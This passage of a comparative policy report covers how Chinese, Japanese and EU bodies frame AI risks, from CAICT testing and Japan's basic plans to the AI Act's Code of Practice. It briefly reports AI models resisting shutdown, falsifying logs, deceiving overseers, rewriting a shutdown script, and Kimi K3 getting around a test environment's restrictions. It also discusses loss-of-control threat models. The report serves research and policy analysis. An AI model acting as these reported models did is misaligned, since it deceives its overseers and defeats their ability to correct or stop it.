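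That choice is defensible if officials will have time to react once the technology matures, but poor if the dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, as TC260 had imagined two months earlier. The multiplication is also weak because nobody knows whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in ten million, and at one in ten million the leak has the larger expected harm. CAICT did hedge by asking for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

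In the same report, CAICT compared Chinese and foreign safety tests. It found that their methods overlap, but foreign tests tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. For example, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT and the company Ant Group read the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, found sensitive categories of content in 6% of it and called this a new type of content security risk. OpenAI's researchers read the same kind of text for signs that a model is planning to deceive someone.

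Chinese testers also look at factual accuracy and cyberattack risk. CAICT found that every language model it tested invented facts in more than 10% of its answers, and that models handling images as well as text did so in more than 30%. It also tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for cyberattack risks that a safety team in San Francisco would recognise, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time.

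Chinese state bodies don't all list the same AI risks. The November report doesn't cover chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The omission surprised the newsletter's editors, because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about the importance of those risks. Three days later the central government issued a white paper on arms control that described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent".

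### The shift during 2026

In January 2026 President Xi Jinping raised the possibility of loss of control while discussing future technologies in general at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body. In July he applied the term to AI in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known use of the term for AI.

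In May, the CAC and other agencies had already told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper conduct by agents, and to leave users the final say over an agent's decisions. They named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning and software flaws. By September 10, four days before Version 3.0 came out, the CAC had also flagged the use of AI in biology as a danger, according to AI Safety in China.

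It is less certain what officials mean by these terms. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reported that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI. It explained that in ordinary Chinese the phrase can mean that a machine stops working as it should or that people can no longer manage it. TC260's framework uses it in both senses. In the passage on robots, a single warehouse machine can go out of control, while in the passage on derivative risks, AI as a whole might. Arcesati adds that "controllable" AI, an old theme of Chinese policy, may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She isn't convinced that China's leaders worry about misalignment the way the core community does.

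National security also affects who counts as the threat. On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI treat these models' hacking ability as a danger if criminals or hostile states get hold of it, but from Chen's position, foreign companies already have it.

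In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it didn't call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects reactions to the essay. The China specialist Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

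Loss of control has certainly become a more prominent topic since CAICT ranked it a medium-low priority a year before this essay. But the essay doesn't show that it is now the top priority, because CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry, *Qiushi* is written for Party members, and neither has published a new ranking. It is unknown whether loss of control now outranks data leaks when officials allocate inspectors and money.

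Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the shift to the progress of Chinese models. While the models lagged, officials saw their safety as a distant concern and relied on rules for applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, officials have more reason to worry about them. An incident in August fits her account. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If Lu is right, the dangers a country takes seriously depend partly on how advanced its own AI is.

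### Companies and researchers

In December 2024 CAICT and an industry alliance published AI safety commitments, which 22 Chinese companies have signed, and in July 2025, 18 companies reported on what they had done. The commitments cover risk management, models, data, infrastructure, transparency and research on frontier safety. The companies' daily work may be narrower than the commitments. CAICT gives Alibaba as an example of a company that manages risk throughout a product's life, and Alibaba's checks cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.

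Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, went further in August 2026 by holding back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 (the trained parameters that let anyone run it) for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Yet Z.ai also wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have begun to believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may see automated AI research mainly as an engineering goal. Remarks by a few leading figures may not represent the whole industry, however. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000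 large language models.

University researchers study a wider range of topics. Concordia AI's database listed more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month. ETO counted roughly 94 a month for 2019 to 2024. The periods differ, but most of the gap must come from ETO's much broader definition, since Concordia focuses mainly on advanced models. In July 2026, Concordia published a new edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China*.

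Some of these papers address the core community's threat models. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that gave ten leading models tasks they could finish only by doing something harmful. Eight of them misbehaved more than 65% of the time, either to avoid being shut down, for instance by falsifying logs, or out of loyalty to a particular user. Models that reasoned better weren't safer. They broke rules openly and justified it, while others used deception. But in automated tests by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, weak agents did harm through incompetence and stronger ones disguised what they were doing.

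Legal scholars are considering what powers the state should have over such systems. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a future AI law to include a "safety valve" that would let the central government suspend a technology that threatened human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁, 2025), by a doctoral student at the Central Party School, takes Chernobyl as the model for an AI disaster. It also discusses how to stop present systems from passing on energy use, ethical debts and social breakdown to later generations, a concern that no company threshold covers.

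Other Chinese researchers start from the coexistence of people and machines. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, co-led a 2025 report with a Cambridge researcher that treats loss of control as a matter for the United Nations. A more philosophical report from Fudan University argues against treating people and machines as opponents and proposes ethical contracts between them. A system would watch for friction between the two sides, pause when it found a conflict and leave the outcome to human deliberation. This assumes that machines will keep to a contract, which a researcher worried about deceptive alignment would doubt.

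Most of what English-language readers know about this research comes through Concordia AI, which now has a seat on TC260's working group. Its summaries are careful, but because it selects news about frontier safety, they probably make concern about the subject look more common among Chinese researchers than it is.

### Rules for AI companions

China still addresses loss of control through guidance, but it has made binding rules about emotional attachment to chatbots. On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", and it took effect on July 15. Companies may not provide minors with virtual partners or family members. They need a parent's consent for users under 14 and must offer modes suited to different ages. They must also prevent minors from seeing content that might provoke extreme emotions or lead them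 to imitate unsafe behaviour.

The final text is less strict with companies than the December 2025 draft. The draft would have required companies to have a human take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. Companies must now take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Tutoring and office assistants are exempt, and the agencies added childcare to the uses they want to encourage, alongside elderly care. The agencies regard AI companions as useful products that can hurt certain people.

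Emotional attachment to chatbots was missing from the behavioural papers that Strauss and colleagues counted. Chinese regulators had drafted rules on it nine months after the period the study covered. They didn't need to settle any argument about superintelligence first, because such attachment fits easily under *anquan*, which means both safety and security. TC260's latest framework also mentions emotional dependence as a risk of robots that provide company or care.

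### Censorship and diplomacy

A sceptic could read the official talk of AI safety as a cover for political control, which is roughly the translator David Cowhig's view. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) dismisses AI doomsday scenarios as a distraction and describes Chinese leaders as interested in how AI can help build a country guided by Xi Jinping Thought. CAICT's account of Chinese testing supports this view to some extent, since "laws, policies, and values" in China include limits on political speech. So does TC260's description of an attack meant to make a model produce illegal information.

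Censorship doesn't explain the rest of the list. A censor gains nothing from measuring how often a coding model writes malware, or from recording that a model rewrote its own shutdown script. But the same officials run both kinds of test and call both *anquan*, so when they announce more safety testing, outsiders can't easily tell whether they mean tests for banned opinions or for sabotage.

The suspicion about diplomacy has better evidence. Xi's July speech accompanied the founding in Shanghai of the World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China hopes to win over developing countries. Less than two weeks after Version 3.0 came out, Xi told President Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Lu points out that a country seeking leadership has an incentive to show that it shares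 foreign concerns, and she leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations in New York calls China's willingness to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety "low".

The China AI Safety and Development Association shows how hard it is to separate expertise from diplomacy. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits prominent Chinese researchers with building the association and expects it to influence the debate on frontier risks at home and abroad, if it can overcome substantial domestic obstacles.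 Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expects the new world organisation to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The researchers' concern may be sincere even if the government values the association chiefly for its foreign contacts.

Official concern about loss of control also predates the current round of diplomacy. It appeared in the first framework in 2024, and Xi made his January 2026 remarks to the Politburo, whose study sessions outsiders know only from summaries.

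A government's demands on companies are a better measure of its priorities than its statements. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, explained in an interview Ding recommends that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government. Lu likewise finds the requirements for underlying models modest. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a specialist says that before Anthropic's Mythos arrived, officials were considering AI safety but hadn't made up their minds about it. They have since written much more about loss of control, but Chinese companies still have firmer duties to protect children who use AI companions than to protect people from a model that escapes human control.

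## Japan: coexistence, human-centred use and light regulation

The Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) opens with challenges that endanger the survival of humankind, such as environmental problems, growing economic disparity and resource depletion. It expresses the hope that AI will help society overcome them. By then, Bostrom had been treating AI itself as such a danger for more than fifteen years.

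### What the official lists contain

A council of 25 people drew up the principles. Its members came from universities, companies such as Toyota, Hitachi and NEC, the Japan Medical Association, and a study group on technology to assist elderly people. They worried that people would depend too much on AI or use it to control others' behaviour. They were also concerned about discrimination, misuse of personal data, and unfair practices by whichever country or company came to dominate the technology. On security, they warned that AI can't always cope with rare events or deliberate attacks. The principles treat AI as a tool and don't discuss systems with goals of their own.

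In 2023 Japan used its G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code asks them to watch for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive hacking, and for models that could copy themselves or train other models. Japanese officials therefore helped negotiate a list of risks quite close to the standard one, though their domestic documents follow it only in part.

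Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Under the four principles in the government's outline of the bill, Japan should keep its own ability to develop AI and make the industry more competitive, support the technology from basic research through to use, ensure that people develop and use it transparently and properly, and take a leading part in international cooperation. The act sets no fines and relies mostly on guidance and voluntary measures. It also requires a national plan. The cabinet adopted the first, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), and replaced it about seven months later with *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026).

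| Danger | Principles, 2019 | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-dependence on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with effects on human relationships |
| Discrimination or exclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | In general terms | Yes | Yes, including attacks by autonomous agents |
| Effects on employment | No | Not among the listed risks | Yes |
| Weapons misuse | No | Not among the listed risks | One line, on terrorism |
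| Automated AI research | No | Not among the listed risks | Only as a new ability |
| Loss of control | No | Not among the listed risks | No |

Japanese officials have taken up cyberattack more fully than any other standard threat model, partly because of an American AI system, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), the government drafted the second plan's warnings with Mythos in mind. Its response includes using frontier models to look for weaknesses in the state's own systems.

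The second plan mentions "AI creating AI" without alarm, in a passage on how agents have improved. The government wants developers to build control functions into their models and people to stay responsible for decisions. The government also warns of large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions, similar to the sudden failure Christiano describes, but the plan doesn't explain how such a chain might start or who could stop it.

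### The danger of using too little AI

Both plans treat slow adoption of AI as a danger. Japan has an ageing population and too few workers, especially outside the big cities, and local governments face rising costs for roads, pipes and other infrastructure. The plans warn that services will shrink without AI and that the country will fall further behind its competitors. This argument has most of the parts of a threat model. The harm starts with a shortage of workers, builds up over years and falls hardest on elderly and rural people, and the government and employers can act on it.

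The first plan warned that Japan "cannot afford to fall behind". According to the second, Japan had fallen further behind faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment by 2025. The government has given 180,000 of its employees access to a generative AI system, partly to set an example. *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a white paper from the Liberal Democratic Party, the main governing party, says the nation's rise or decline depends on how quickly, widely and safely it rebuilds its institutions around AI.

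This changes how to judge the hospital chatbot from the earlier example. A chatbot that misses one urgent case in twenty is worse than a nurse who misses one in fifty, but it may be better than having no nurse. A tester who looks only at the chatbot's errors will overlook the patients whom nobody would otherwise have seen. But the comparison with having no nurse holds only if the hospital could not hire one by paying more or recruiting abroad. The expected gains are also modest, since the government projects that faster adoption will add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth.

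Some Japanese critics think the government has struck the wrong balance. The Yomiuri Shimbun editorial *Aren't AI risks being downplayed too much?* (2025) called the government's approach "far too simplistic" and asked for firm legal rules. Its examples were fake advertisements in which celebrities seem to recommend investments, and children's photographs turned into sexual images. It also raised concerns about people losing their jobs and their ability to think. It did not mention systems that escape control, so even this criticism stays close to the government's own list of risks.

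### Tests that companies can run themselves

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, studies how to test AI systems and advises on standards. Its definition of AI safety in the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The definition includes psychological and economic harm as well as physical harm, and would clearly apply to an unaudited hospital chatbot.

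Much of the institute's work is practical help for businesses. It published a guide to what they should evaluate and another on red-teaming, then added detailed procedures after trying the methods on a prototype system. In September 2025 it released a free testing tool, with its source code and data, because many companies lacked the expertise to turn the guides into tests. About ten companies have since joined a task force to suggest improvements. The institute also helps update the voluntary national guidelines for businesses.

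Its January 2026 advice on incidents is based on the assumption that some will happen, and it focuses on limiting the damage. This approach suits a case such as a hospital chatbot leaking personal data, because the hospital can disconnect the chatbot and warn patients. It would help little if people lost control of an AI system and could not regain it.

A newer project, JAI-Trust, is building a shared set of safety and security tests for Japanese generative AI. Sekine (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, explains that developers may struggle to evaluate their own models, or may do so dishonestly, so researchers, companies and government should agree on the tests. About 60 people attended the first meeting in autumn 2025, and the project moved under the institute in the 2026 fiscal year.

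The institute's work is moving closer to that of its British and American counterparts. The second basic plan adds the evaluation of frontier models for threats to national security. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported a draft plan to double the institute's staff. The same draft also proposed looser rules on personal data to help AI developers.

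### From control to a relationship

Danit Gal, then a researcher at Keio University in Tokyo, placed East Asian attitudes on a spectrum from tool to partner. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (2019), Gal found that Japan's official principles were moving towards the tool end while Japanese society "actively seeks and creates partner-like AI and robots". Heath's (2020) summary of the chapter gives examples such as Pepper, a humanoid robot that its maker marketed as a friend, a sibling and a possible love interest.

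Treating a machine as a partner also has dangers. Gal describes an "Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox", in which designers make a product to serve people but give it the traits of a desirable companion. One Japanese company sells a home assistant in the form of a holographic young wife. Such a product might obey every instruction and still reinforce contempt for women or make a lonely customer lonelier. A test for loss of control would not detect these harms.

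Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo who was on the council behind the 2019 principles, writes about coexistence with far more powerful AI. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), he assumes that people may be unable to control a superintelligence as they wish. Following Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, he expects it to put its own survival first. He therefore wants researchers to study how people could live alongside it while keeping as many of their present values as possible. He calls this research a last bastion and accepts that humanity may never need it, because somebody might find a way to keep control or decide to stop development.

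Yamakawa's approach requires a safety team to know whether an AI system would go on treating people well when they can no longer correct it or shut it down, whereas a team aiming for control needs to know whether people still can. How the system would treat people depends partly on what it gains from them. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 to the system in every round, while betrayal is worth 5 at once and 1 in each later round, because the system has lost people's help. If each round counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total and betrayal 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. But if the system can manage without people, so that each round after a betrayal is worth 4, betrayal is better whatever the value of *d*.

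Yamakawa recognises this difficulty and proposes research into what people could offer a superintelligence, and at what stage it would no longer need them. Another hope is that it would come to care about people even if it didn't need them. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) uses the term "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis" for the idea that advanced AI may develop benevolent values under certain conditions. The hypothesis concerns systems that don't yet exist, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt it.

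Even Yamakawa's programme keeps some means of control. In 2024 he suggested investigating switches that would let people attack a superintelligence with electromagnetic pulses, or bluffing that such switches exist. He warned that these measures could destroy the trust that coexistence depends on.

The two approaches conflict most sharply over who should control dangerous technology. At a meeting described in the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa argued that friendly AI systems could take over managing technologies such as nuclear weapons. He also proposed an "AI immune system" of AI systems that monitor and restrain rogue ones. To anyone worried about deceptive alignment, giving a model control of nuclear weapons because it seems friendly would be close to the worst possible mistake. Yamakawa answers that people may be the greater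 danger, given their history of conflict.

*The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which Yamakawa published in June 2025, calls for people and AI systems to "flourish together". A LessWrong reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would first require solving alignment or control. Another replied that the manifesto also supports that work and doesn't require equality, though the announcement refers to pursuing well-being "on equal terms". The objection seems right for a system powerful enough to ignore people, but the proposal has more to offer if AI systems are partly aligned, or if none of them is strong enough to do without the others. Zeng Yi and colleagues in China make a similar case in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025).

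### Do Shinto and robot stories explain it?

A popular explanation is that Japanese people are at ease with intelligent machines because of their religion and childhood reading. Shinto and some Buddhist traditions allow that objects may have a spirit or Buddha-nature, and some owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo have held religious rites for broken ones. The friendly robots of *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon* have been popular for decades. Heath's summary lists these reasons alongside practical ones, including the need for elder care and a slow economy.

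Surveys give the cultural explanation less support than one might expect. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of negative attitudes to robots among 467 people in seven countries. Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The sample was far from representative, since about half the respondents came from online communities for Aibo enthusiasts. The Cabinet Office figures quoted in The Yomiuri Shimbun measure use rather than feelings, but they don't suggest unusual enthusiasm either. Only 27% of Japanese respondents had used AI services, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China.

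Gal's comparison also makes it hard to explain policy by culture. South Korean dramas are full of robot friends and lovers, and China has a robot monk with more than a million followers, yet she finds that policy in both countries favours tools. Japan's policy increasingly does too. Not all Japanese roboticists think of their machines as companions. Ken Tomiyama, who works on artificial emotions for robots, defines a robot in Carnegie Council's *Virtual Emotion for Robot* as "a useful, clever tool". A fondness for robots has not kept Japan ahead in building them either. The Cabinet Office of Japan's (2026) table of nine humanoid robots includes five American models, three Chinese, one Norwegian and none from Japan.

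In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues that officials and companies imagine and design robots in ways that reinforce conventional gender roles and the existing political order, and that publicity videos exaggerate what the machines can do. She has also written about robots as an alternative to immigrant care workers. On this account, enthusiasm for robots owes much to choices about families and immigration, and appeals to ancient beliefs can make those choices look natural.

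Culture may still affect how people express the idea of coexistence. Yamakawa says being Japanese has undoubtedly influenced his proposal, and the manifesto appeals to a tradition of welcoming robots as companions. The labour shortage is a better-supported explanation for government policy. Officials cited it as a reason in 2019, 2025 and 2026, and the principles and the second plan don't mention Shinto.

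### The alignment community

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) is the main meeting point for Japanese alignment researchers. Yamakawa is a director, and since January 2026 the network has included the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, a section for his work on coexistence. Kadoi, a LessWrong user who wrote about ALIGN's founding symposium, describes the network as the academic counterpart to both the government's safety institute and an industry association for AI governance. Representatives of all three said they wanted to work together.

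Its members didn't start from a separate Japanese account of the danger. Takahashi, a biologist and AI researcher at the national research institute RIKEN, introduced ALIGN at an international conference in June 2024 (Takahashi 2024). His *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), the English version of a paper he presented in Kagoshima in 2018, cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yamakawa's 2024 proposal cites both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Both men take the core community's account of loss of control seriously, and Yamakawa disagrees with it mainly about what to do if control fails.

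The funding Takahashi acknowledges in that paper came from Japanese public research programmes, so money from the core community doesn't explain his interest, at least in that case. Bostrom's ideas seem to have reached Japan mainly through books and papers. Few ideas have travelled from Japan to the core community. Yamakawa's LessWrong profile shows 61 karma, and the only comment on his 2024 proposal announced a workshop on the same subject.

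## Europe: fundamental rights and systemic risk

European Union (EU) policy on AI starts from the legal rights of individuals. A company that rejects a job applicant because of her sex has violated her rights even if it does so only once, and the state has a duty to protect her. EU law also treats many AI systems as products, which must be safe before anyone sells them. A danger doesn't have to be catastrophic or new to count under either approach.

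Adding up harms can give a different answer from looking at rights. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 urgent cases a year, 800 in patients who speak the majority language and 200 in patients who speak a minority one. Its nurses miss 5% of the urgent cases in each group, for a total of 50. A chatbot would miss 10 of the 800 and 20 of the 200, for a total of 30. Someone who counts only the total would choose the chatbot, but a lawyer would notice that it doubles the error rate for minority-language patients to 10%. The hospital might still be able to justify using the chatbot, but it would have to give its reasons and look for a less harmful way to get the same benefit.

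Britain needs separate treatment because it left the EU in 2020 and because London and Oxford are hubs of the core community. A threat model's popularity in Britain is therefore poor evidence of an independent European view. The core community also has members on the continent. Researchers in Prague helped develop the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems replace them.

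### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. It bans some practices and classes other uses as "high-risk", such as analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Companies may pursue high-risk uses only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The Act also sets duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones must look for and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the risk that a model could help someone attack a power grid.

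The EU changed the timetable through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the law came into force on July 27, 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

| Duties | Example | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | Some kinds of social scoring | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Checking whether an advanced model could help with a cyberattack | August 2025 |
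| New bans | Systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent | December 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Ranking job applicants | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | Safety functions in a lift | August 2, 2028 |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the dates for the new bans. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators delayed the high-risk rules because they wanted technical standards in place first. These standards are meant to turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures for companies.

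National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause, and the table supports that. But the delay is uneven, because the duties closest to the standard list are in force in December 2026, while people ranked by software for jobs, university places or loans must wait another year for the Act's main protections. The same delay would probably apply to the hospital chatbot, since the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use.

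Older laws on discrimination and personal data still give these people some protection. The Omnibus also gives developers more legal room to process personal data to check for bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### How red lines became "concerns"

Some of the Act's bans go back to an argument among 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for AI. They came from universities, companies, trade unions, and consumer and civil rights groups. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members had very different ideas about ethics, and basing the text on fundamental rights was an important step towards common ground. They also thought that grounding the guidelines in human rights would make them easier to accept outside Europe.

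Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, had the job of defining "red lines", meaning things nobody should do with AI in Europe. He worked with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that, after several workshops, Metzinger and Bergmann's list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

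A leaked early draft listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. In the draft the group published in December 2018, these had become "critical concerns", and the members said they couldn't agree on how concerning the items were.

The *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) also had a subsection on longer-term concerns. One was an artificial general intelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Even if its designers had carefully given it human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived each round of improvement. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made much the same argument. Another concern was that conscious machines might suffer on a large scale, which isn't a main category of danger in the company frameworks. The draft conceded that such scenarios might be very unlikely,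 but recommended research to reduce the uncertainty because the harm could be very high.

The final guidelines came out on April 8, 2019, without the term "red lines". They still had a short paragraph recommending regular assessment of long-term concerns, but they named superintelligence and artificial consciousness only in a footnote, which added that many people considered them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta slightly overstate the change when they write that the section on long-term risks disappeared completely, leaving only a footnote.

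Metzinger blamed industry, which employed 26 of the 52 experts, 23 at companies and three at lobbying associations. Only four members specialised in ethics. In slides for the European Parliament that March, Metzinger (2019) wrote: "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more." Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC also thought industry dominated the group too much. She told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

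Industry pressure is a plausible explanation for the loss of the red lines, but a weaker one for what happened to the long-term concerns. Klöver and Fanta report that the AI ethics academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if those concerns stayed in. Smuha recalls that members argued about artificial general intelligence until the last hour of their final meeting, and that the two sides often didn't match the interest groups. As coordinator she had reason to defend the process, but Klöver and Fanta, who were much more critical of it, describe a similar split. What happened to the long-term concerns seems to be partly a result of the same disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics that Roytburg and Miller later found in conference papers.

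The core community took part in this argument but didn't lead it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes about existential risk, helped Metzinger with passages that the group didn't adopt. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment but also quoted Metzinger's view that the result was still the best document of its kind in the world. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to fund the Puerto Rico meeting, was one of the 52 experts.

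British specialists in existential risk commented on other subjects. Avin and Belfield wrote *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* at the Cambridge centre that had helped to organise that meeting. The response recommended ways to prevent malicious use, such as red-teaming and secure hardware, and called the "robot apocalypse" a narrative with obvious shortcomings. If the core community had been campaigning to get superintelligence into European policy, the response was a good opportunity that the Cambridge centre didn't take.

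Metzinger's red lines fared better than he expected. Even the final guidelines treated human dignity as absolute and advised against going ahead with a system when no ethically acceptable trade-off existed. Two months later, the same group recommended exploring binding rules for its critical concerns. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, also urged the Commission to set red lines. The AI Act eventually banned some forms of social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Act doesn't cover military uses, including autonomous weapons.

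### Four named risks in the Code of Practice

The long-term concerns returned in July 2025, when the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the code's commitments are for the largest developers. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two commitments for all developers of general-purpose models and 16 more for those whose models posed systemic risk. The drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies in the second group.

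The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the part for these companies, lists the four "specified" risks: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Six years earlier, the expert group couldn't agree whether a voluntary ethics document should include the possible causes of a loss of control.

Every company that signs must assess the four risks. For each one it must also define measurable levels of ability, including at least one that its model hasn't yet reached, much as companies do in their own safety policies. Discrimination goes through a longer procedure:

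1. The company draws up a list of possible risks. The Code gives it examples to draw on, including discrimination, invasion of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animals.
2. It examines each one. A systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.
3. If the company concludes that discrimination meets this description, it must analyse the risk and decide what level is acceptable. It may use criteria other than levels of ability if those don't suit.

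The second step can easily exclude discrimination, because small, old models also discriminate. The procedure is meant to identify harm from unusually strong abilities, but the hospital chatbot endangers patients because it handles their language badly. A company could still keep either risk on its list, since the Code mentions bias and unreliable performance as possible sources of systemic risk, but it would have to argue for including it against its own commercial interest.

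Rights groups had complained about this while the Code was in draft. The third draft, from March 2025, put discrimination and several other rights risks on a separate list for companies to consider. Critics replied that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and that a voluntary code shouldn't make assessing that harm optional.

The final Code is stricter than that draft because companies must at least go through the procedure. But each company decides for itself whether a rights risk qualifies, so the critics were right about the likely effect.

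The drafters base their answer on a narrow reading of the Act. In a statement published with the final text, they asked the Commission to make clear that these duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced abilities. They also wrote in the Code that other EU laws complement it. On this view, biased hiring software is a serious problem that belongs under the high-risk rules, and a chapter that applies to about a dozen companies doesn't need to cover it again.

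That division of labour made sense when the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the main ones now won't apply until December 2027, which leaves a gap of well over a year. The division also puts much of the burden on the wrong company. If a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a large developer's model, and the model undervalues women's work experience, the firm can test for the bias and perhaps correct some of it, but only the developer can fix the model for everyone who builds on it.

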